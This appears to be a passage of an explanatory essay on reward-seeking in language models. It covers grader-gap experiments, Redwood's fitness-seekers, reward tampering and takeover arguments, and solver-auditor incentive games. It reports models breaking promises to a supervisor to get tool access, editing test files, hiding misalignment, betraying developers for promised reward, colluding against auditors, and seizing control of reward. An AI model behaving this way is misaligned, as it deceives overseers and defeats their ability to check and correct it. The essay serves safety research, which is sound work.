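Unlike the cleaning robot, language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so an update can strengthen thoughts about graders from the start. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context. Working out what the grader rewards can help with programs, essays and conversations, whereas recognising rubbish helps only where there is rubbish. These are reasons to expect reward-seeking, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular model has learned it.

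### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) changed what models believed about their graders and measured how far the models' behaviour shifted to match. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

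Simpler methods have serious drawbacks. A researcher could read the model's written reasoning, which is sometimes explicit. When a user asked one model for an odd number and a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, the model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and its written reasoning often does not match what it finally does. A researcher could also state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the way the user wanted.

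The team instead used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a claim as true. They used about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described only what somebody preferred and never showed a model acting on that preference, because a model trained on such examples could have copied the behaviour without caring about the grader.

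The first claims were about three questions of programming style with no right answer: whether to build a Python list with a list comprehension (a compact expression) or an ordinary loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors gracefully or stop.

Changing one belief at a time did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and so wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might adopt a grader's preference because it takes that preference as a clue to what users want.

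The solution was to train two copies of each model, each on a conflict between the grader and another authority. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the result as

Grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

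Here f is a feature such as comprehensions and ¬f is its opposite. G_f means that the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means that the other authority prefers the opposite. The gap is the difference between the two copies in how often they use f. Some invented rates illustrate it:

| What the model does | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
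| Tends to follow the grader | 70% | 20% | +50 points |
| Tends to follow users | 20% | 70% | −50 points |
| Uses comprehensions more after reading about them, whoever prefers them | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A gap in percentage points can look small when a model nearly always or nearly never uses a feature. The team therefore also compared log-odds, log(rate/(1 − rate)). A change from 20% to 70% is 50 points, or 2.2 in log-odds. A change from 90% to 99% is 9 points but 2.4 in log-odds, because the odds rise from 9:1 to 99:1.

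### Tests on models with known tendencies

To check the measurement, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. One version learned to please users, another to please the grader, and the third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the authority that the version had learned to please. For example, the version that had learned to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users.

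On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader over users. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the researchers think training did not fully overcome this. Training did move the gap towards users, so the change in the gap may be more informative than its sign.

Redwood Research supplied a more independent test, using two models it had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. The table gives the grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

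| Model | Original version | Version trained to exploit its reward |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The difference between the models matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more explicitly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that training had produced more than a single narrow behavior.

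The evidence is much stronger for gpt-oss-120b than for Kimi K2.5. Each rate came from a single finetuned copy, and when the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rate varied by 4 to 6 points. The repeated runs shared over 80% of their documents, so independent runs would probably vary more. The 53-point rise for gpt-oss-120b is far outside that range, but Kimi K2.5's gap rose only from 0 to 7 points when the documents set the grader against users.

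### A gap that grew during training

The team then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

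On average, the grader's advantage over every other authority grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues estimated the probability that each gap had grown. It was 1.000, to three decimal places, for each of the three pairs that included the grader, and between 0.62 and 0.98 for the others. Even a small increase can have a high probability, because these figures don't measure how much a gap grew. In tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, however, the probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown was only 0.17.

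Late checkpoints might also have followed the grader more because they remembered the documents better. In the answers with the longest reasoning on ten of the sets of tasks, about 11% of the late checkpoint's answers mentioned what it had learned from the documents, compared with about 1% of the early one's. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The grader's average advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of those ten sets, so the comparison relies on few and possibly unusual answers.

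Another possibility is that as a model gets better at programming, it may associate code more closely with graders than with users or company executives. The team could test this with scenarios where the grader and Python's official style guide conflict, but has not yet done so. The gap also grew in scenarios other than routine programming, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

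Quotation marks are harmless, so the team used the same method to test a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The model then gets a programming task that requires a restricted tool, and it can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model made this promise and then broke it.

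| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at about the same rate before reading the documents, so the 87% does not show that they made it dishonest. Its behavior changed much more when it believed instead that the grader rewarded honesty, and it then mostly kept its word. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, and the researchers suspect this is because both sets drew attention to honesty.

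In a transcript the researchers picked as an example, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which will fail if the model gives up, so it makes the promise and uses the tool.

The 9% suggests that a model will usually be honest if it believes its grader rewards honesty, but that honesty might disappear if the model believed nobody was grading it. Højmark and colleagues also warn that alignment training might change only a reward-seeker's beliefs about what graders reward, a prediction about future training that this experiment did not test.

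### Reward hacking and reasoning about oversight

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the grader scores a task. A model can do this out of habit, without representing a grader, for instance by marking every difficult test to be skipped. A strict reward-seeker, meanwhile, may behave impeccably if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

Metagaming is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. A model may suspect that a request is a test and then do what the user wants regardless of the grader. These invented cases show how the categories can overlap:

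| What the model does | Reward hacking | Strict reward-seeking | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips hard tests out of habit | Yes | No | No |
| Suspects a test but still does what the user wants | No | No | Yes |
| Reads in its task that a grader prefers short code, and writes short code for that reason | No | Yes | No |
| Guesses that a hidden grader checks only two cases, and writes code that handles only those | Yes | Yes | Yes |

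Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. They note that grader awareness is not a direct measure of reward-seeking. A model may be aware of a grader without changing its behaviour in response.

### What the grader gap cannot settle

The experiment measures finetuned copies to learn about the original model. This works only if the documents changed the intended beliefs and little else. The researchers did not compare the copies with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts, but they did check that the models Redwood had trained still exploited flawed tests more than the unmodified models did.

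A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The team had to adjust its documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, and models sometimes failed to use beliefs they could state correctly when asked. A new model might show no gap because it doesn't try to satisfy its grader, or because it didn't recall the documents while programming. A more capable future model might notice that someone had implanted its beliefs and hide its real preferences.

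The gap also reflects only the authorities the researchers chose to compare. A model could follow its grader over the company's executives and still give most weight to something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. The evidence of growth during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. It is good evidence that such growth can happen, but not that all reinforcement learning causes it.

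### Fitness-seekers

Even a large gap would not show why a model follows its grader. It might want approval for its own sake, or want to avoid changes to some other goal. Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seekers" for models whose goal is to do well in the process that selects which behaviour survives. Reward-seekers are one kind, and Redwood describes others that care about something slightly different:

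- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward.
- A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the return that reinforces its current action.
- A deployment influence-seeker wants developers to choose it for use, even if it has to give up reward now.

Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, so every action has the same return and the first two kinds behave alike. They can differ if an overseer also scores each action separately, because a return-on-the-action seeker may accept lower scores on other actions to raise the score of the current one.

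Redwood distinguishes all of these from schemers, which do well in training only as a means to some long-term goal. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning to connect good scores with that goal. If training never requires this step, the model may lose it and become a fitness-seeker. Redwood treats this as one consideration among several, not as a prediction that fitness-seekers will arise.

Reward-seekers and influence-seekers should behave differently in what Redwood calls an "honest test". Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should accept, even if it expects developers to reject it afterwards. An influence-seeker should decline, because accepting would keep it out of deployment.

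Suppose developers have ten candidate models, of which six are aligned, three are reward-seekers and one is an influence-seeker. If the test works perfectly and they discard every model that accepts the offer, the misaligned share falls from four in ten to one in seven. But the remaining misaligned model is the influence-seeker, which hides its misalignment. Redwood worries more that developers will train against the test, which could teach reward-seekers to disbelieve the offer. Even without that training, a model might disbelieve the offer because developers could interrupt the test as soon as it misbehaved.

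Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how such models could cause harm. The most immediate danger is that they produce work that looks good where someone is likely to check but is poor elsewhere. This matters most for tasks that are hard to check, such as AI safety research. Models might also develop more ambitious goals while in use, or help an outsider who offers them what they seek. Very capable models might eventually seize control, because that would secure their reward more reliably than trusting people to keep providing it.

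Redwood describes this analysis as speculative. The o3 results support one of its premises, that training can make a model more responsive to its grader. They do not show which kind of fitness-seeker a model is, since all three kinds would have reason to satisfy a grader whose scores affected the outcomes they seek.

### Agents that intervene in the provision of reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne make a more formal argument about taking control of reward in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. All the agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the camera reads.

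The agent can find out what determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, the reward depends on the number the camera reads, and the agent can get the maximum reward without improving the world.

Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and the test takes one step, in which the agent loses at most that step's reward. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent gains 0.4 on every later step, or about 400 in total. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives that hypothesis a probability above about 0.15%, so an agent could be more than 99% sure that its reward comes from the box and still have reason to test the alternative.

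Once the agent controls its reward, it benefits from making interruptions less and less likely. People who wanted to restore the camera, or to use the same resources for something else, would be in its way. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must be able to think of both hypotheses, plan rationally under uncertainty, and start without an overwhelming bias towards the intended hypothesis. It must give up little by testing them. It must also have some way to secure its reward and be capable enough to defeat people who try to stop it.

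Turner's argument challenges the assumption that a trained agent seeks reward. An agent that searches for plans with the highest predicted reward fits this assumption, but policy-gradient updates do not necessarily produce such an agent. A robot whose goal is to put rubbish in bins has no reason to put a piece of paper in front of a camera to raise its reward. The grader-gap results weaken this objection for language models, because they show that a model's beliefs about a grader can direct its choices. They do not show a model planning to take over its source of reward.

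Another objection is that the agent may lose more reward by testing than it would gain. If developers had an even chance of catching the agent and would then end its rewards, it could expect a total of at most about 500 from testing, even if it were certain of the camera hypothesis. It would get 600 by leaving the camera alone. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne would reply that a sufficiently advanced agent could avoid being stopped, so the deterrent works only while developers can detect tampering. They also recognise designs that might avoid the problem, such as agents that imitate people or plan only over short periods.

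### Promises from distant parties

A reward-seeker could help somebody else take control of its reward if it expects to be rewarded for helping. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers a person or an AI that wants power and promises a model high reward later. Developers can look for promises that arrive through a shared memory or a hidden message, but Redwood also thinks it plausible, though "quite uncertain", that a model could respond to someone who never contacts it.

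The model would have to infer the offer. Whoever ends up in power could, with little effort, reward past actions that had helped them, for instance by retrieving a record of the episode and training the model on it with a high reward. They could also simulate the model's present situation and reward helpful choices there. A model that could not rule out being in such a simulation might act to please whoever ran it.

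Suppose a model gets a reward of 0.9 for obeying its developers and nothing for betraying them, but thinks there is a 2% chance that a distant party will win and reward the betrayal. If that reward is 1, betrayal has an expected value of only 0.02, but if it is 100, the expected value is 2 and the model would betray its developers. The argument therefore depends on whether the model values ever larger rewards. *Fitness-Seekers* mentions that some training methods limit how much a very high return can reinforce an action, which may produce models that value returns only up to a point.

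A promise of distant reward could have more influence when betrayal doesn't lower the model's current reward. If developers could not tell betrayal from the alternative, both would earn 0.9 now, and even a 2% chance of a small extra reward would favour betrayal. Redwood expects the problem to be most noticeable in high-stakes situations, because many parties would want to influence the decisions made in them.

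One objection is that the distant party would have no reason to reward the model once it had won, the same commitment problem that arises with paying an employee after the work is done. Redwood answers that rewarding a model would take so few resources that even a slight inclination to keep the promise might be enough. A model might also not count what it was promised as reward. For example, a reward-on-the-episode seeker might think that its episode ends long before anyone could keep the promise.

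Developers could try to make their own offer more attractive by giving the model most of what it wants while it appears to cooperate. Redwood also proposes training copies of a model in situations that look identical but have reward functions designed by different people, then deploying only the copy whose rewards came from the developers. This is meant to teach the deployed copy to respond only to the developers' incentives.

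Højmark and colleagues provide evidence for one part of this argument, since their models changed their behaviour after reading documents about a grader's preferences, before receiving any reward based on those preferences. But the documents described a grader that scores the model's work during training, not a stranger who might reward it years later. A more direct experiment, which Redwood lists as future work, would test whether models trained to seek reward consider how their decisions affect who will be able to reward them.

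## Overseers who are themselves trained by reward

A model that tries to satisfy its grader has reason to behave well only where the grader checks its work, and the grader may be seeking rewards too. Labellers paid per example earn more by skimming, and a grader trained by reinforcement learning can learn to skip checks if doing so increases its reward. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this problem with two language models. The solver answers questions or writes code, and the auditor decides whether to check the result. Both learn from rewards set by a third party, the principal.

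The idea comes from the economics of crime. Agarwal and colleagues trace it to a 1968 paper by Gary Becker and the literature that followed, which treats misconduct as a rational response to incentives. An offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. If an offence brings 0.5 and the penalty is 2, a 25% chance of being caught cancels the gain. In 1974, Becker and George Stigler considered the pay of law enforcers.

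Neither language model has to think about being caught, because both can be reward-seekers in the broad sense only.

### What the solver and the auditor gain

Let p be the probability that the solver behaves well and q the probability that the auditor checks. A solver that behaves well gets a reward r_A. One that misbehaves gets an extra gain Ω, for instance because a reward model likes persuasive wrong answers, but it receives r_M instead of r_A if the auditor checks. The auditor earns s_catch for exposing misbehaviour, loses s_false for a false alarm, and pays s_audit for every check. If every check reveals the truth, then

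Solver's advantage from behaving well = q(r_A − r_M) − Ω

Auditor's advantage from checking = (1 − p) s_catch − p s_false − s_audit

Suppose r_A is 1, r_M is −1 and Ω is 0.5. Suppose also that the auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 1 for a false alarm and loses 0.2 for each check. The solver's advantage is then 2q − 0.5, and the auditor's is 0.8 − 2p.

Neither side can settle on one action. If the solver always behaved well, each check would lose the auditor 1.2, so it would stop checking. The solver would then gain 0.5 by misbehaving. But if the solver always misbehaved, each check would earn the auditor 0.8, so it would always check, and the solver would do better to behave. The only Nash equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both sides choose at random with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

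q* = Ω / (r_A − r_M) = 0.5 / 2 = 25%

p* = (s_catch − s_audit) / (s_catch + s_false) = 0.8 / 2 = 40%

The next table shows what happens to this equilibrium when the principal changes one reward.

| Change | Good behaviour | Auditing | Misbehaviour that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Solver's penalty rises from −1 to −3 | 40% | 12.5% | 52.5% |
| Auditor's catch reward rises from 1 to 4 | 76% | 25% | 18% |
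| False alarms cost the auditor nothing | 80% | 25% | 15% |

### Why a harsher penalty does not improve behaviour

The solver's penalty does not appear in the formula for p*, because the solver's behaviour has to leave the auditor indifferent, and the auditor's rewards have not changed. When the penalty rises to −3, the solver at first behaves better. The auditor then gets less reward from checking than from not checking, so it checks less until misbehaviour is as attractive to the solver as before. The principal ends up with the same amount of misbehaviour, and the auditor catches less of it.

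A larger catch reward, by contrast, makes misbehaviour rarer. The auditor then gains from checking even when misbehaviour is rare, so misbehaviour has to fall further before the auditor is again indifferent between checking and not checking. But the reward has to grow steeply, from 11 for 90% good behaviour to 119 for 99%.

The formula comes from older work on inspection games, in which an inspector decides whether to check somebody who may break a rule, and Agarwal and colleagues do not claim it as their own. Game theorists call the effect of the penalty the "paradox of penalties". In laboratory experiments, people inspect less when punishments are higher, as the theory predicts, but offenders respond to punishments more than it predicts. *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, a 2004 paper by Luciano Andreozzi, argues that rewarding inspectors does not always help either. These results are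 a good reason to test what a particular pair of learners does before trusting the formula.

### Why learners may not reach the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, the solver earns the same reward whether it behaves or not, so it has no incentive to return to 40% if it drifts. The drift changes only what the auditor learns to do, and the auditor's response then changes the solver's incentives.

Suppose that the auditor starts out checking a little too often, and that in each round p moves by 0.1 times the solver's advantage from behaving well and q by 0.1 times the auditor's advantage from checking.

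| Round | Good behaviour | Auditing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 8 | 52% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 11% |
| 24 | 24% | 25% |
| 32 | 41% | 44% |

When the auditor checks often, the solver's behaviour improves. The auditor then checks less often, the solver gets worse, and the auditor becomes strict again. Each swing is larger than the last, as with the flattering model and the giver who tires of flattery. A principal who looked only at round 8 would see the solver behaving better than at equilibrium and might think the system was working, just as the auditor's checking rate was about to fall well below 25%.

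Not every learning rule spirals outwards like this one, but Agarwal and colleagues cite proofs that a broad family of no-regret learners can cycle and that mixed equilibria cannot reliably attract these learners. They therefore judge rewards by the behaviour that training actually produces.

### Searching for better rewards

The principal in the method has its own ranking of outcomes, called the principal value. A correct solution is worth most. A wrong solution that the auditor catches is worth something, an admission that the solver cannot answer is worth a little (0.1), and a wrong solution that the auditor misses carries a heavy penalty. The principal can give the two models any rewards that lead to outcomes it values, even if those rewards don't follow this ranking.

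An outer loop searches for such rewards. It chooses from a library of eight reward profiles, each a full list of what the solver and the auditor earn for every outcome. One profile pays more for abstaining, another punishes false alarms more heavily, and so on. The loop repeats these steps:

1. Choose a profile.
2. Train the solver with the auditor frozen, then the auditor with the solver frozen.
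3. Measure the principal value on fresh problems.
4. Update the estimated value of that profile.

This is bilevel optimisation, as in some versions of RLHF, but the outer loop treats the choice of profile as a bandit problem instead of differentiating through the learners' updates. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks from several options and sees only the result of the one it picked. The outer loop uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each profile from a bell curve centred on that profile's estimated value, then picks the profile with the highest score. The curve is wide for profiles with few recent trials, so the loop keeps trying them. The weight of each past result is multiplied by 0.9 each round because the value of a profile changes as the two models learn.

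The models also need time to adapt before the loop evaluates a profile. With total training held roughly constant, 40 long rounds gave better results than 80 medium ones, and 160 short rounds gave the worst, though Agarwal and colleagues ran each schedule only once.

### Experiments with coding models

The solver and the auditor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model for programming. Given a problem, the solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor saw the program and wrote one test meant to make it fail, or abstained. Standard tests then determined whether the program was correct. Both models learned by a policy-gradient method that compares eight outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

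Agarwal and colleagues compared the adaptive rewards with three alternatives that used the same number of training steps. A hallucination here is a wrong program that the solver submits instead of abstaining. Before training, hallucinations made up 61.9% of all the solver's outputs on held-out problems.

| Training | Solver's reward for a correct program | for a wrong one the auditor catches | for a wrong one it misses | for abstaining | Hallucinations after training |
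|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive rewards | 1 | varies | varies | varies | 28.6% |
| Fixed default profile | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 1 | no auditor | 0 | 0 | 62.2% |

The adaptive rewards cut hallucinations by 52% compared with the best alternative. Much of the reduction came from the solver abstaining, and it chose fairly well when to do so. When it had to answer every problem, it failed 86% of those it would otherwise have skipped, compared with 58% of all problems.

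The default profile failed because, partway through training, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that it had too little reason to check once correct programs became common, as in the theory. That may be true of the training problems, but the solver was still wrong on about 60% of held-out problems, so there were plenty of bugs to find. The profile also never penalized the auditor for abstaining, while it deducted 2 for a malformed test and 1 for a false alarm.

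With the auditor quiet, the solver no longer had a reason to abstain. A wrong program that went uncaught earned 0.1, the same as abstaining, while a correct one earned 1.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative of dropping the auditor and giving the solver a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. The solver abstained on 97.5% of held-out problems and solved only 1.5%, earning about 0.11 per problem. The solver trained with adaptive rewards got 42% right when forced to answer everything, which would have earned 0.42 per problem under the same rewards. The collapse was therefore partly a failure to learn a good policy for the given rewards, as well as a failure of reward design.

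On 400 newer problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, the adaptively trained solver hallucinated 56.8% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained with rewards of 0 or 1, a relative reduction of 32%. But the adaptively trained solver also solved fewer problems overall, and its principal value was lower than the original model's. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to its frequent abstentions, which suited the difficulty of the training problems but not the newer ones.

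### Whether the search made the difference

The fixed profiles were weak competitors in that two of them gave the solver no reason to abstain, and the default profile gave it none once the auditor had gone quiet. A reader who discussed the work with one of the researchers also questioned whether the default profile was a strong baseline. The search ranked it near the top, but only after other profiles had shaped the two models. The reader suggested comparing the adaptive rewards with a fixed average of the profiles the search had used.

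The researcher agreed to consider adding this test but did not expect it to change the results. He argued that the method would still be supported if the average did well, because nobody could find the average without running the search.

The paper's figures weaken this reply. Over 80 rounds, the search chose each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times. The profiles' final estimated values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, while the random part of each score had a standard deviation of at least 0.3, so the choice was nearly random. The average of the profiles it used is therefore almost the same as the plain average of all eight, which anyone could calculate in advance.

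That average would probably be a much better baseline than the default profile. With profiles weighted by how often the search used them, abstaining earned the solver 0.17 and an uncaught error earned it 0.02, so the solver had a reason to abstain even when the auditor was silent. The search may still have helped by choosing certain profiles at certain times, or the constant variation may have kept the models from settling into a bad pattern. A run that picked profiles purely at random would help distinguish these explanations.

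Each main result also comes from a single training run. The experiment is good evidence that rewards can determine whether an auditor keeps working, since the auditor went silent under the default profile but not under others. The evidence that bandit search is a good way to find rewards that keep it working is weak.

The trained solver also contributed more than the trained auditor. Pairing the trained solver with the original auditor raised the principal value from −0.05 to 0.18, while pairing the original solver with the trained auditor raised it to only 0.09.

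### Reliance on a trusted judge

Coding problems come with tests that show who was right. The same reader objected that many alignment methods work well if developers can assume a reliable, if costly, way to settle disputes. Getting good behaviour where nobody can check is harder, and depends on how a model generalises from cases that people have checked. The researcher replied that interaction between models provides a training signal that developers have not yet used, and that he was not dismissing other methods.

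That reply defends the method's usefulness but does not answer the objection. The LiveCodeBench results show that some caution carried over to unfamiliar problems, but those problems also had tests, and the solver had no way to tell that a particular answer would go unchecked. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem of getting reliable supervision.

The theory also covers a judge that makes mistakes. If the judge condemns 70% of bad answers and 30% of good ones, and the rewards stay the same, the equilibrium rate of good behaviour falls from 40% to 25% and the auditing rate rises from 25% to 62.5%. If the gap between the judge's two condemnation rates drops below 25 points, even constant auditing cannot make good behaviour more rewarding than bad, and the principal needs a larger penalty.

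An unreliable judge also lets the auditor earn rewards from the judge's errors. If the judge condemns 10% of good answers and the catch reward is above 11, the auditor gains from challenging even a solver that always behaves well. At equilibrium, the solver always behaves well and the auditor always audits, which Agarwal and colleagues consider undesirable because audits may be expensive.

### Collusion and random review

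The game assumes that the solver and the auditor do not cooperate against the principal. At the original equilibrium, the solver earns 1 on average and the auditor earns 0. If the auditor agreed never to check, the solver could misbehave every time and earn 1.5, while the auditor would still earn 0. If the solver did the auditor even a small favour in return, both would be better off.

The arrangement is fragile if the auditor seeks only its own reward, because it could earn 0.8 by checking a solver that always misbehaves. Some researchers hope to use this pursuit of reward against collusion. If training explores thoroughly enough, an auditor that ignores flaws should discover that reporting them earns more reward. But two copies of one model might share a goal they value more than this reward, or deliberately avoid exploring. Other researchers doubt that a two-player game can prevent collusion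 between very capable systems, and would rather use large, varied groups.

But adding auditors does not necessarily increase scrutiny. Suppose two auditors in the original game work independently and each gets the full reward for its own catches. The solver is still indifferent when the chance that at least one auditor checks is 25%, so each would check only about 13% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that auditors may rely on each other or copy each other's false alarms. They suggest rewarding complaints that contribute to a correct verdict, though it may be hard to tell which complaints did.

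They proposed random review as their main safeguard but did not test it. The auditor flags answers it classifies as wrong, and a judge reviews all of these plus a random share ρ of the rest. The random selection is hidden from both the solver and the auditor. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both can lose reward, so the auditor can no longer leave errors unflagged without risk.

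Suppose the auditor never flags anything, ρ is 10% and the judge makes no mistakes. Misbehaving then loses the solver an average of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 it gains. The penalty would have to be harsher than −4 to deter it. A harsher penalty does work here, because the principal sets ρ in advance and ρ does not fall when the solver improves. The principal benefits from committing first, like the leader in a Stackelberg game.

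*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) also concludes that frequent audits curb "rent", economists' term for income someone collects without creating anything of value.

Random review also lets the principal estimate how many errors the auditor misses. If the judge reviews 8 of 80 unflagged answers and finds 2 errors, the estimate is 20 errors in all 80, because each reviewed answer stands for ten. The estimate is correct on average but imprecise, since one more error among the eight would raise it to 30. It also includes only errors the judge can recognize, so it leaves out any mistake that always fools the judge.

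### Proposals that borrow from debates and courts

Other proposals from 2026 change how a judge reaches its verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model, Alice, proposes a solution and another, Bob, debates it with her. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which replaces human judgements with a model's.) A language model reads the whole debate and decides whether Alice was right, and its decision is her reward. After training, developers use only Alice's first answer. Bob is there to make the training reward more accurate, so his behaviour matters little as long as Alice learns to answer correctly. The reward still depends on a judge that can be swayed by an argument.

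Some proposals would let the solver appeal. A solver with an impossible task, such as analysing a file that nobody supplied, can earn reward only by cheating. In an appeal, it could instead report the problem and attach evidence that a second judge could easily check. To discourage baseless appeals, the solver would state the probability that its appeal will succeed and lose the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The solver minimises its expected loss by stating its true estimate. For example, if it thinks its chance is 30%, it expects to lose 0.21 if it says so and 0.57 if it claims 90%.

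This rule alone would discourage all appeals, because a solver loses nothing by never appealing. The principal would also have to insert some tasks it knows to be impossible, or sometimes ask a solver that did not appeal to estimate the chance that an appeal would have succeeded. The rule also rewards a solver for predicting the second judge's decision, so it rewards telling the truth only if that judge is usually right.

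Developers could also ask the solver to confess any cheating after it finishes, and reward accurate confessions. They would have to keep this reward separate from the task reward. Otherwise the solver could learn to cheat in order to have something to confess.

Economists have also begun to study the general problem using mechanism design, which looks for rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired outcome. *what transactive energy already knows* describes a working paper by Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, on how to govern an agent whose abilities and goals nobody can fully observe. In the solver and auditor game, by contrast, the principal can calculate the right penalty only because it knows what the solver gains by misbehaving. If the true gain were 1 instead of 0.5, a principal that reviewed a random 10% of answers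 would need a penalty harsher than −9 to deter a solver with a silent auditor. A principal that assumed a gain of 0.5 and chose −5 would wrongly believe it had removed the incentive.
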